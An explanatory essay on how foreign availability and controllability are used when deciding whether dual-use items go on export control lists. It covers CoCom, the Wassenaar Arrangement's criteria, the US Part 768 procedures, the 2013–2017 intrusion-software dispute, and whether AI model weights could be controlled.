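# Foreign availability and controllability as tests for putting dual-use items on a control list

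## Control lists and the two questions asked before an item is added

An export control list is a published list of goods, software and technology that nobody may send abroad without a government licence. Most of the argument about such lists concerns dual-use items, such as machine tools, computers and encryption software, which have both civilian and military uses. Before adding an item, officials often ask whether the country they want to keep it from can already get it elsewhere (foreign availability). They also ask whether anyone can police the item's movement (controllability).

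Governments ask these questions because they regularly end up requiring licences for things their rivals can already buy. In the 1980s an American firm needed a licence to sell the Soviet bloc a personal computer of the IBM PC/AT type, built around Intel's 80286 chip. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), written to advise the US government on its controls, reported that by the end of the decade manufacturers had made well over a million compatible machines, dealers sold them through many channels worldwide, and the cheapest cost close to $1,000. A Soviet buyer turned away by an American dealer could buy from someone else, so it is hard to see what the licence requirement achieved. It is similarly hard to see what a licence requirement would achieve for AI models that anyone can download.

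### How a control list works

An exporter may need a licence to sell a listed item abroad, and officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use system under the Export Administration Regulations. Its list describes items by technical specification. *The Export Administration Act*, a 2010 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, explains that whether a shipment needs a licence also depends on the country and the recipient.

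The entries range from very exact to very loose. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study, describes the American list of the mid-1980s, which ran to 128 pages and 240 entries. One entry covered pulse modulators with a peak power above 20 megawatts, and another covered "other electronic and precision instruments" not listed elsewhere. The chapter also shows how broadly the word "export" applied. An engineer who explained a controlled process to a foreign visitor in Ohio, or let the visitor look over the equipment, was exporting technical data. A foreign company reselling American goods could also need American permission. Exporters had to work all this out themselves, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

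National lists largely follow lists that supplier states have agreed among themselves. For conventional arms and dual-use items, the main forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 participating states according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile, *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Members settle the common lists by consensus. According to the Arrangement's own account, each member then applies them through its own law and at its own discretion, so two members can agree that an item belongs on the list and still decide differently about selling it to the same customer. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), a code letter under an entry shows which regime it came from: W for Wassenaar, M for the missile technology regime, and A for the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page carries the current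 lists, agreed at the 2025 plenary, and the criteria for choosing items, which include foreign availability and controllability.

### Foreign availability and controllability

An item has foreign availability when the target of a control can obtain something comparable from a source the control does not reach. *Export Controls* (1988), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, described such items as products freely available to the Soviet bloc from other countries. Controllability is the extent to which authorities can detect, count and stop transfers of the item. It depends more on the item's size, its price, how people sell it and how easily they can copy it than on who else makes it. An item can do well on one test and badly on the other, though people often confuse the two.

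Supercomputers in 1990 were scarce and controllable. Only a few firms made them, in quantities of tens or hundreds. Each machine had a serial number, was too big to move unnoticed, kept an internal record of its users and needed service from its maker for much of its life. The National Academies subpanel called such goods "high-walls" products and thought controls on them could work.

Some five-axis machine tools are available and yet controllable. These machines cut metal along five axes at once and make parts for missiles and aircraft engines. In July 2009 BIS found that buyers could get certain models from sources in China and Taiwan, and it recommended ending the licence requirement for those destinations, the Congressional Research Service reports. A machine tool is a bulky piece of capital equipment with a known maker and a factory address, so American officials could probably have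 kept track of the American ones. That would not have kept the capability out of China. (Even large machines slip through. In the 1980s Toshiba's machine-tool company and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union a nine-axis one, an affair that Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, a history published in 1991, treat as a turning point in the politics of the subject.)

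A specialised program that a single American company sells and nobody abroad can match is still nearly uncontrollable. Once someone has obtained a copy, getting it to a forbidden destination is "a trivial matter", in the subpanel's words, because it can be carried in a pocket or sent over a telephone line.

The PC/AT fails on both counts. Other countries made it, and nobody could have followed a million small boxes through chain stores and resellers.

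The subpanel tried to turn this last category into a rule. A computer product would count as a commodity, which no government should try to control, if it met six of these eight conditions:

- at least a million units made worldwide
- a price under $25,000
- at least two source countries outside CoCom, the Western export control committee of the day
- several channels of distribution
- other products able to do the same job
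- a volume under one cubic metre
- no special qualifications needed to buy it
- little or no dependence on the maker for service

Only the source-country condition is directly about foreign availability, and since meeting six of the eight conditions is enough, a machine made entirely inside CoCom could still have qualified. The subpanel was therefore prepared to stop controlling some products that the Soviet Union could get only from the West, because they were too small, cheap and numerous to track.

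Controllability also depends on which country is applying the controls. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford thesis that draws on interviews with the officials who negotiate the lists, argues that it is not an objective property of a technology. The United States can monitor its borders and check outgoing goods far better than many other countries can. An item that looks controllable to US officials may therefore not be controllable for another member of the same regime, and the member with the weakest border controls limits how effective a common list can be.

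### Why a control can fail, and what it then costs

The availability test is used because, if the target can buy an equivalent elsewhere, refusing a licence loses the exporter a sale and denies the target nothing. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, an attack on American policy, argues that refusing licences for advanced computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools leaves the products in circulation and merely takes the business away from American producers.

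The clearest example is the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union, although grain is not a dual-use item. President Carter restricted grain sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The United States could easily stop its own exports, but the embargo still failed. According to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Soviet Union seems to have found other suppliers, and the embargo probably cost the American economy at least as much as it cost the Soviet one.

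Sales can also remain lost after a control ends, because foreign manufacturers who worry about American licensing start designing American parts out of their products. According to the Congressional Research Service, managers at Daimler Chrysler Aerospace reportedly told their purchasing staff to do this for defence and space products. The total cost of lost sales is uncertain. Wallerstein and Snyder cite a consultant's estimate that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. That figure covers all American controls, including those on items the Soviet Union could not have bought elsewhere, so only an unknown part of it comes from controlling items that were available elsewhere.

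The first argument for the controllability test is that controls on easily smuggled items burden honest firms without stopping smugglers. An honest firm applies for a licence, waits, and may lose the order, while a smuggler can put a disk in the post. The National Academies subpanel added that futile controls waste enforcement effort and damage the credibility of the whole list. America's allies had been complaining about the list's credibility for years. According to the National Academies study of 1987, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan all argued that a shorter list, without the widely available items, would be more credible and easier to enforce.

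The two weaknesses compound. In an invented example, the target has a 10 per cent chance of failing to find the item elsewhere, and the authorities have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping it from leaving their own territory. The control then keeps the item from the target 9 per cent of the time. Perfect enforcement would raise that only to 10 per cent, so better enforcement does not answer an objection based on foreign availability.

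People who want stricter controls mostly dispute how the availability test works in practice. One complaint is that foreign substitutes may not be comparable. Advocates of computer controls argued that American machines came with better service and networking, often at a better price, and that linking ordinary processors to imitate a supercomputer created engineering problems. On that view, controlling an "available" item still delays the target, raises its expenses and reduces the performance it can get. Another complaint is that the test lets the least scrupulous supplier decide what is controlled. The Congressional Research Service cites a non-proliferation advocate who warned Congress that, under such a test, American firms could sell a hostile state whatever it could get from a "rogue buyer" (presumably meaning a rogue seller).

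Both complaints seem right about a yes-or-no version of the test. They are much weaker when the foreign product is as good and plentiful, as with the PC/AT.

The harm from imperfect enforcement depends on how easily the recipient can copy the item. If a country needs hundreds of machines and smugglers can bring in only a dozen, the control still keeps out most of what the country needs. But a single leaked copy of software may be enough to defeat the control, because the recipient can make more copies.

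Evans points out that export control debates are conducted in terms of security, so a company cannot get far by talking about market share. Instead, it argues that the item is available elsewhere, has little military significance, or is impossible to control. These claims may well be true, but the people making them often stand to gain. Officials have interests too, and the National Academies subpanel found that American agencies interpreted undefined terms such as "sufficient quantity" in whatever way suited their own concerns.

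### From CoCom to AI models

These arguments developed around CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Every member had to agree before CoCom added an item to its lists or approved exports of the most advanced items to the bloc. Foreign availability was rarely an issue in the early years, because the United States was the only source of many advanced products. As Western Europe and Japan caught up, American exporters regularly complained about foreign availability.

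According to Wallerstein and Snyder, Congress first recommended considering foreign availability in licensing decisions in 1969. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory task force urged the government to focus less on finished products and more on know-how and key manufacturing equipment, and Congress endorsed this in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Amendments in 1985 tried to limit the Commerce Department's power to refuse licences for goods with comparable foreign sources. The formal American assessment of foreign availability comes from this series of laws. When the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale came to light in 1987, it ended serious talk of loosening controls for the rest of the Reagan years. CoCom closed in 1994 and was replaced in 1996 by the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members cannot block one another's sales.

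Extending this old dispute to AI models requires some new terms. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored as files that anyone who has them can copy, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it, although a large model needs a good deal of hardware. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's outputs. Even then, a competitor can try distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs to copy its abilities. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Rule-makers like it because they can write it into a list entry as a number, which they can't do with "dangerous capability".

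Unpublished weights resemble the specialised program that only one company sells. Perhaps nobody else has anything as good, but one stolen copy is enough to give a rival the capability. Once somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, the case is closer to the PC/AT, except that the download may be free and customs officers have no shipment to inspect. Governments have to ask whether listing an AI capability still denies it to anyone when a rival can download comparable weights or copy the capability cheaply. If a listing can only delay rivals, they also need to know how long the delay would be and what it would cost their own exporters.

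## The Wassenaar Arrangement's selection criteria

Governments agreed on the Wassenaar criteria in 1994, while negotiating the Arrangement as a successor to CoCom, and amended them in 2004 and 2005. The criteria take up less than a page of the Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018).

### What an item has to satisfy

The main condition is that items on the dual-use list should be "major or key elements" for the "indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities". A footnote defines military capabilities by reference to the Munitions List, the Arrangement's separate list of arms and other goods designed for military use. Anyone proposing a new entry therefore has to connect the item with something on the Munitions List, and it isn't enough to show that the item is advanced or that a rival's economy would benefit from it.

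Members should also evaluate the item against four further criteria:

- whether buyers can get it from suppliers outside the Arrangement
- whether governments can police its export effectively
- whether a list entry can describe it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it

The foreign-availability criterion counts only what is available "outside Participating States", so it is narrower than the ordinary idea of foreign availability. A product on sale in another member state doesn't count, presumably because that member will apply the new control too. But each member makes its own licensing decisions, and Russia is a member while China is not. Read literally, the criterion counts a product made in China as available but not one that a buyer could get only from Russia. The criterion also doesn't specify a buyer. CoCom could ask whether the Soviet bloc could get a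 machine. Under the founding rules in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the Arrangement is not directed against any state, so members can ask only whether outside suppliers exist.

The criterion on specification adds a third test to foreign availability and controllability. An exporter must be able to tell from a product's data sheet whether the product needs a licence. Evans reprints the members' drafting guidelines, which call for thresholds on parameters that industry already uses. The guidelines also discourage "subjective" controls, which treat the same item differently depending on what the buyer does with it.

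An item that another regime already controls should not normally go on the Wassenaar list. Members can make an exception if they need wider coverage or if the two regimes address different concerns.

### Whether any criterion is a veto

As worded, none of the four criteria is a veto. Members "should" evaluate items against them, but the text doesn't specify what to do with an item that does badly. It also sets no thresholds, unlike the National Academies subpanel's rule for commodity computers. Only the criterion on other regimes has a stated consequence, and it is qualified by "normally".

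In practice, according to Evans, a government that wants to add an item has to argue that it meets all the criteria, while a government that wants to remove one need only argue that it fails at least one. These requirements apply only to the arguments governments make. Every change needs consensus, so foreign availability alone can't keep an item off the list or remove it. An item that has become available worldwide stays on the list until every member agrees to remove it, and any member can block an addition for reasons unrelated to the criteria.

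Availability does work as a fixed rule in one place, the general notes at the front of the dual-use list. These exempt software and technology "in the public domain". They also exempt most software that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that buyers can install without much help, though this second exemption does not cover encryption software. Governments do not have to weigh anything in these cases. Freely downloadable AI model weights would probably qualify for the public-domain exemption whether lawyers classed them as software or as technology, so to control them, members would have to rewrite the notes as well as agree on a new entry.

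The dual-use list contains two shorter lists with stricter tests. Items on the Sensitive List must be key elements "directly related" to advanced conventional military capabilities, and their spread must threaten to significantly undermine the Arrangement's objectives. General commercial materials and components should not be on it. Members draw the Very Sensitive List from the Sensitive List, and its items must be "essential" for the most advanced capabilities. Neither test includes availability or controllability, so these criteria matter only when members decide whether to put an item on the dual-use list.

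The higher tiers have a modest practical effect. A member may approve a sale of a Sensitive List item that another member refused within the past three years, but it should tell the others within 60 days, preferably within 30. For Very Sensitive items, the Wassenaar Arrangement recommends case-by-case licensing and suggests conditions such as a promise not to re-export, but these recommendations are not binding.

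### From proposal to national law

Evans describes the yearly cycle as it ran in the late 2000s. In winter a government decides what it wants to change and fills in a form whose thirteen sections include foreign availability and controllability. It circulates the form in early March so that other members can work out a position before their technical specialists, the Expert Group, meet for two weeks. Members submit about 60 proposals in an average year. The specialists agree on some of them quickly and send the harder ones to working groups. Governments negotiate wording and thresholds during the summer, and the Expert Group meets for another two weeks in the autumn. The proposals it agrees on then go to the plenary, the annual meeting of all the members, usually in December. A government can resubmit a failed proposal the following year, but by an unwritten rule it has to withdraw and rework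 the proposal after three years.

The evidence in a proposal can be very thin. In February 2007 one government proposed tightening the controls on fibre lasers by lowering the power threshold from 100 watts to 5 watts for certain lasers with a very narrow bandwidth. It argued that these lasers were light and efficient enough to run on batteries, and that someone could build them into a portable weapon for dazzling people at long range. Under foreign availability, it wrote that only the United States had them. Under controllability, its whole answer was that the lasers had been on sale only since October 2006, so nobody yet knew how many there were. This hardly addresses whether anyone could police the exports, but Evans takes it as a claim that control was likely to be feasible.

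After the plenary, each member must write the change into its own law. Members that adopt the Wassenaar lists directly can do so at once, while others need most of a year to translate the text or fit it into a different list. The European Union is one of the slower adopters. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the EU update covering the regimes' 2024 decisions came into force on 15 November 2025, more than eleven months after the December 2024 plenary. A change that a government began drafting in the winter before that plenary would have taken nearly two years to come into force in the EU.

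A cycle this long makes timing difficult. A former British official told Evans that the hardest decision is often when to propose a control. If officials act too early, the subject is still academic research, but if they wait, the knowledge may enter the public domain, where it can no longer be controlled. Governments also limit the number of proposals they make because the Expert Group has limited time.

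Members sometimes deal with doubts about an entry by attaching an expiry date. If they do not review the entry before that date, the text reverts to its earlier version. Because members decide by consensus, a member that opposes an expiring entry may only have to withhold its agreement to a renewal, whereas it would need everyone's agreement to remove a permanent one.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

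Intrusion software meets the criteria on paper, but nobody can specify it cleanly. Members agreed to control it at the December 2013 plenary, along with systems for monitoring internet traffic. They wanted to stop companies selling hacking and surveillance tools to governments that would use them against dissidents and journalists.

The entry defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or alter data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Members controlled the equipment and software used to generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself. Such a control would presumably have covered every infected phone that its owner took abroad.

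But people who defend computers do many of the same things. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Companies that test a client's security use software that generates and delivers exploits. A researcher who privately sent a foreign manufacturer a working exploit, with an explanation of how to build it, could be exporting controlled technology. Publishing the same material would have been exempt because it would then be in the public domain. The entry therefore restricted private warnings more than publication, even though private warnings give a manufacturer time to repair a flaw before criminals learn of it.

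Google and Facebook were among the critics, according to Wikipedia's article on the Arrangement. They objected that the entry would hinder security testing and the sharing of threat information, and would do little about suppliers in countries outside the Arrangement.

The EU had added the entry to its own list by the start of 2015. In the United States, BIS published a draft rule for comment in May 2015. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS intended to generally refuse licences for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the manufacturer. BIS received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. BIS did not go ahead with the draft, and in 2016 the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry itself.

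The renegotiation took until the December 2017 plenary. Members narrowed the loose wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They exempted software that only delivers authorised updates, and technology exchanged to report a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it or to respond to a cyber incident. The United States did not implement the revised entry until March 2022, more than eight years after it had joined the original consensus.

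The entry had the most difficulty meeting the criterion of clear and objective specification. A spy agency's supplier and a security tester may use nearly identical code, and the difference between them is whether the owner of the target computer has given permission. The drafting guidelines discourage this sort of distinction, but the 2017 revision relies on it. The same explanation of an exploit is exempt if the sender wants the flaw fixed and may need a licence otherwise. That was probably the right choice, but it means that an official cannot tell from a data sheet whether the exemption applies, because it depends on the sender's purpose.

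Foreign availability was a concern because Israel and China both have capable firms and are outside the Arrangement, although Israel bases its own controls on the Wassenaar lists. Exploits are hard to control because they are small files that anyone can email, while commercial surveillance systems are easier because the vendor has an office and staff and usually supports the customer for years. The link to military capability was arguably the weakest part of the case for control, since the customers that worried people were mostly police forces and intelligence services.

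### Consensus since 2022

Members argued over intrusion software for four years, but they all still wanted the list to work. That shared aim has been less clear since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In a June 2026 briefing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta report that Russia has been vetoing new entries and that several major proposals have failed since 2022.

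The Arrangement still works, however. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, a 2022 SIPRI review, Brockmann points out that it has a small procedural advantage because its chair issues a statement in the chair's own name after each plenary. The Arrangement could therefore still report its results when the nuclear and missile regimes failed to agree on public statements.

Members still agreed on some additions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) lists new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor. Members also kept their earlier controls on digital investigation tools. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) lists new controls on equipment for making certain electronic components. The additions in the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) include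 sub-orbital spacecraft and technology for making the metal powders used in advanced 3D printing. Most of these items are fairly narrow. Larger proposals, such as those on quantum computers and semiconductors, were pursued outside the Arrangement.

Like-minded governments added items they had discussed at Wassenaar to their national control lists. In September 2024 the United States imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment, technology for a new type of transistor, and metal 3D printing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes these as technologies on which international partners had reached "broad technical agreement". The rule also created a licensing exemption for countries that adopt equivalent controls. This is a sensible answer to foreign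 availability because it gives other supplier countries a reason to control the items too.

The EU needed longer, partly because its common list had followed the decisions of the international regimes. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that in May 2024 ministers committed to finding a way to write into EU law controls that Russia had blocked. The November 2025 update did so. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a law firm's summary, calls the new entries the "500-series" of EU-only controls and says to expect similar ones in Britain. The EU entries include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips.

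A Russian veto therefore does not stop other members from controlling their own exports, but their controls reach fewer countries. Many countries outside the Arrangement copy its lists. György Molnár, the head of its secretariat, told an arms trade conference in August 2026 that the lists were "a global standard" and mentioned regular talks with 45 partner countries (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*). A country that copies the Wassenaar list will miss the quantum entries unless it also checks the American or European lists. Members that stay out of the parallel controls can also become alternative suppliers, and the official foreign-availability criterion does not count them.

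Some people would rather replace the forum. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes discussions between American and European officials about a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. SIPRI finds that proposals for alternative arrangements have gained little support and that the existing regimes still play a unique role. American interest has declined, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

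At the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025, members mostly revised existing entries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Unlike the statements of the three previous years, it mentions no new controls. Members removed entries on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and light systems because they judged that these no longer had any military significance. Their stated reason was therefore based on the main condition, not on foreign availability.

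None of the chair's four statements from 2022 to 2025 mentions an entry for AI models or their weights. The closest item is the 2022 update to the controls on high-performance computers. At the end of November 2026, the lists agreed in 2025 were still current, and the next plenary was due in Vienna in December.

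## The United States foreign-availability assessment

Only governments can use the Wassenaar criteria, but an American exporter who thinks a control is pointless can claim foreign availability under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations (*Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*). If the Secretary of Commerce agrees, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally has to drop the licence requirement.

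Part 768 covers only US national security controls. An entry may also be controlled for a foreign policy reason, such as fighting terrorism, and a finding of foreign availability doesn't oblige BIS to drop a licence requirement based on that reason. Part 768 also excludes encryption products that the government moved from its munitions list under a 1996 order.

### Who can file and what counts as evidence

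Anyone may ask BIS at any time for a decontrol assessment, which can end the licence requirement for everybody. The Secretary of Commerce can also start one without a request. A company that BIS has refused a licence can ask, within 90 days, for an assessment of that refusal. If it succeeds, it gets a licence only for the items, quantities and countries in its application. Technical advisory committees, made up of specialists from industry and government, can also certify that an item is available, but only for "controlled countries", a list of mostly communist and formerly communist states.

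BIS refuses a licence if approving it would itself make the control ineffective, even where the applicant has shown that foreign supplies exist. This stops a series of individual licences from undoing the control. A control can still be effective despite foreign supplies if foreign makers could fill the applicant's order but could not supply everything the destination country's armed forces need.

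A claimant should identify the foreign product and its maker, compare the product's performance with that of its American counterpart, estimate how many the maker produces, and describe how much the product depends on American technology or parts. BIS accepts evidence such as catalogues, repair manuals, sales receipts, photographs, an exhibit at a trade fair, or a sworn account by someone who saw the machine running. It also accepts a letter from a foreign official promising that the government would not block a sale. BIS warns that a single piece of evidence rarely proves a criterion.

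The exporter has to persuade the US government that a competitor's product is as good as its own.

### The four criteria

BIS can recommend a finding of foreign availability only if the evidence meets all four criteria.

An item is "available-in-fact" to a country that makes it or can obtain it from a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based Part 768 on the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as later amended, which defined availability more broadly. The Act also counted an item as available if the supplier country restricted exports ineffectively. Under the Act, putting an item on a control list did not by itself prove effective control. The Act therefore applied a controllability test to foreign governments. It also counted supplies from America's partners in export control, which the Wassenaar criterion leaves out. BIS now takes a narrower view in its guidance to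 exporters. It suggests that companies consider a claim if their competitors are in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and tells them that goods sold under licence by a member of a control regime ordinarily do not count. In Part 768 itself, that exception applies only to sales to non-controlled countries.

A "non-US source" is a person located outside American jurisdiction. A claimant can show that a source qualifies with the foreign maker's address, a parts list, or a report that the maker has no financial or administrative link with an American company. If the foreign product contains American parts, BIS wants to know their value, since the United States may be able to cut off the product's supply by controlling those parts.

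To meet the "sufficient quantity" test for a controlled country, foreign suppliers must be able to provide enough for its military needs, so that American sales would not add significantly to its military potential. Suppose the country's army needs 200 machines and its civilian factories would buy another 5,000. A foreign maker that can supply 200 may meet the test, even if most of the factories go without. BIS asks the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies what the army needs, because the claimant will seldom know. The claimant can still offer indirect evidence, such as spare capacity in foreign factories or signs that the country isn't trying to buy the item in the West. The test suits machinery better than software, because an army can copy software.

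To be of "comparable quality", a foreign item must have the characteristics that the control list specifies and resemble the American item in function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance, service life and anything else that bears on the reason for the control. This partly addresses the complaint that foreign substitutes are often worse than their specifications suggest. But because technological approach is included, a product that does the same job by a different method could fail the test even if the difference wouldn't matter to the army using it.

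The test is easier for sales to non-controlled countries. An item qualifies for faster licensing if a foreign item of "similar" quality is available without effective restrictions, and BIS doesn't have to measure quantity. However, the supplement to Part 768 that should list the eligible items is empty.

### From claim to decision

BIS first decides whether a claim has enough evidence to justify an assessment. If so, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register and gathers information from other agencies, companies, foreign governments, classified databases and trade fairs. It then makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides. The Secretary has to consider the views of the Defense and State Departments, but under the 1979 Act the decision explicitly did not need their approval. A claimant can appeal a negative finding.

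The deadline depends on who started the assessment.

| Who starts it | Destinations it can cover | Deadline for a determination |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other claimant | Any country | Four months, with the outcome published within five |
| A technical advisory committee | Controlled countries only | 90 days |
| The Secretary of Commerce | Any country | None |

The 1979 Act, as amended, counted the four months from the day the Secretary received a company's claim. Part 768 counts them from the start of the assessment, which BIS begins only when it judges the evidence sufficient, so a claim can wait for some time before any deadline applies. For controlled countries, the rules also allow allied governments up to four months to review the proposal.

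When a positive finding leads BIS to remove its national security controls on an item, it must also remove them from similar items whose capabilities do not exceed that item's. The finding therefore works rather like a change in the threshold of a list entry. For example, if BIS removes these controls after finding that China can buy a cutting machine accurate to two micrometres, it must also remove them from an American machine of the same type that is accurate only to five. Without this rule, exporters would need a separate assessment for every weaker model, and in the meantime the better machine would be easier to export than the worse one.

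### The national security override

If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the President can still keep the control by deciding that ending it would harm national security. This national security override lasts six months. The President can extend it once, by up to twelve months, by certifying to Congress that negotiations to remove the foreign supply are progressing and that the control is still needed. BIS must publish the reasons for the override and an estimate of its economic cost.

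An override gives the President at most eighteen months to eliminate the foreign availability, and the government must use this time to negotiate with the supplier countries. If a supplier agrees to stop supplying the target, BIS keeps the control but lets American firms export the item to that supplier country without a licence. If the negotiations fail, BIS must remove the licence requirement for the destinations the assessment covered.

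This rule is reasonable when the supplier is an ally that might change its policy. It works badly when the target country makes the item itself, which also counts as foreign availability, because American diplomats would have to persuade that country to stop supplying its own army.

The early record suggests that Presidents did not override findings automatically. In a 1988 audit, GAO reported that the Defense Department had asked for an override in four cases. President Reagan declined in three, which involved 16-bit microcomputers, precision grinding machines called jig grinders, and wire bonders, which connect chips to their packaging. Defense still caused delays. The White House communicated the decisions in June 1987, but Commerce did not publish its finding on jig grinders until December because the agencies were still arguing about whether foreign availability existed.

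### From the 1979 Act to the 2018 Act

Until the early 1970s the law let the government control an item even if a rival could easily buy it elsewhere. In 1977 Congress told the President not to control items available from other countries unless national security required it. Section 5(f) of the 1979 Act required the Secretary of Commerce to review foreign availability continuously. The Secretary could not require a licence for an item found to be available abroad unless the President intervened.

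A change in the wording of section 5(f) made claims of foreign availability harder to prove. The version that the U.S. Congress passed in 1979 required foreign goods to be of "sufficient quality" to make the control ineffective, while the amended section required "comparable quality". The original wording clearly covered a foreign machine that was worse than the American one but good enough for an army's purposes, and the later wording may not.

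In other respects the amendments greatly helped exporters. If the Secretary missed the deadline for publishing a decision on a company's claim, the government lost the power to require a licence for the item. The Secretary also had to accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them. Part 768 contains neither provision, though it still defines "reasonable" and "reliable" evidence.

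Another amendment made unilateral national security controls, which the United States imposes without its allies, expire after six months by default. The government could keep renewing a control if the Secretary had found that there was no foreign availability. If the President was negotiating for other countries to adopt the same control, the government could renew it only twice, for six months each time.

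The 1979 Act expired in August 1994, and the government then kept its rules in force mostly by executive order, according to a 2002 GAO report. In 2018 Congress repealed almost all of the 1979 Act and passed the Export Control Reform Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's chapter *Export Control Reform* (2019).

The 2018 Act is much vaguer about foreign availability. Section 1754(a)(6) requires the Secretary to set up a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity to make an American control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity". Congress did not define the mechanism, which could mean removing the control or asking the foreign supplier to adopt one. The section contains no deadlines, no duty to decontrol, no presidential override and no rule about weaker items. It is broader than the old law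 in one way, since it applies to any item controlled under the Act, while Part 768 covers only national security controls.

The 2018 Act states as policy that unilateral controls "generally are less effective" when foreign suppliers widely offer the item, and that the government should limit such controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. This is a much weaker constraint than automatic expiry after six months, because an official who wants to control a widely available item only needs to identify a specific interest that the control protects, which is rarely difficult.

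The Act sets up a separate process for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. When choosing what to control, officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public a chance to comment. The first factor resembles a foreign-availability test, but it covers what other countries are developing as well as what a target can already buy. The third depends on both availability and controllability. Officials consider these factors before imposing a control, whereas a company can use Part 768 only against a control that already exists. But officials only have to consider the factors, so they can impose a control even if any of the three weighs against it.

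The State Department must then propose adding the technology to the relevant international regimes' control lists. If a regime hasn't added it after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether security concerns justify keeping the American control. The control continues unless officials decide to end it, whereas the old law required them to justify renewing a unilateral control or let it expire.

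### Part 768's legal standing in 2026

BIS has never rewritten Part 768 to fit the 2018 Act. In May 2026 the regulation still gave the repealed 1979 Act as its authority, and it still told the State Department to send certain proposals to "the former COCOM regime". Its list of controlled countries included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of them now members of both NATO and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The list also included Ukraine but not Iran, so under Part 768 Iran is a non-controlled country. (Other American laws restrict trade with Iran, so this has little practical effect.)

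The regulation is still in force, however, because the 2018 Act keeps export control rules made under the old Act in effect until the government changes or revokes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the paperwork that claimants submit, cites section 1754(a)(6) of the 2018 Act as the legal authority. BIS thus appears to treat Part 768 as the process that Congress told it to establish. The out-of-date references probably matter less than they seem to, because BIS can substitute current institutions. For example, its guidance lists talks with the Wassenaar Arrangement as one possible result of a positive finding.

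The bigger change is that exporters' main protections now rest on a regulation instead of a statute. BIS could lengthen the deadlines or abolish the duty to decontrol by amending Part 768, as long as it kept some kind of assessment process. The 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the general federal law on agency rule-making and judicial review, so BIS would not have to ask for public comments under that law, but the government would have to notify two congressional committees in advance. A company that thought BIS was ignoring its own rules would struggle to get a court to intervene.

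### How often anyone has used it

GAO's 1988 audit has the fullest figures and covers roughly the first four years of the programme. By July 1987, Commerce had begun 35 assessments and completed nine. It removed controls because of foreign availability in two of the nine, on automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers and on a type of infrared laser detector. In three others, including one on floppy disks, it decided that the existing rules did not require a licence. It found no foreign availability in the remaining four. In the second half of 1987, it found foreign availability in several more cases.

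Commerce was supposed at the time to decide claims within 90 days, but the nine completed assessments took an average of 16 months, and one unfinished case had been open for nearly four years. The assessments were slow partly because foreign manufacturers do not readily give the US government information about their products. The office had 19 staff in May 1987, and fewer before that.

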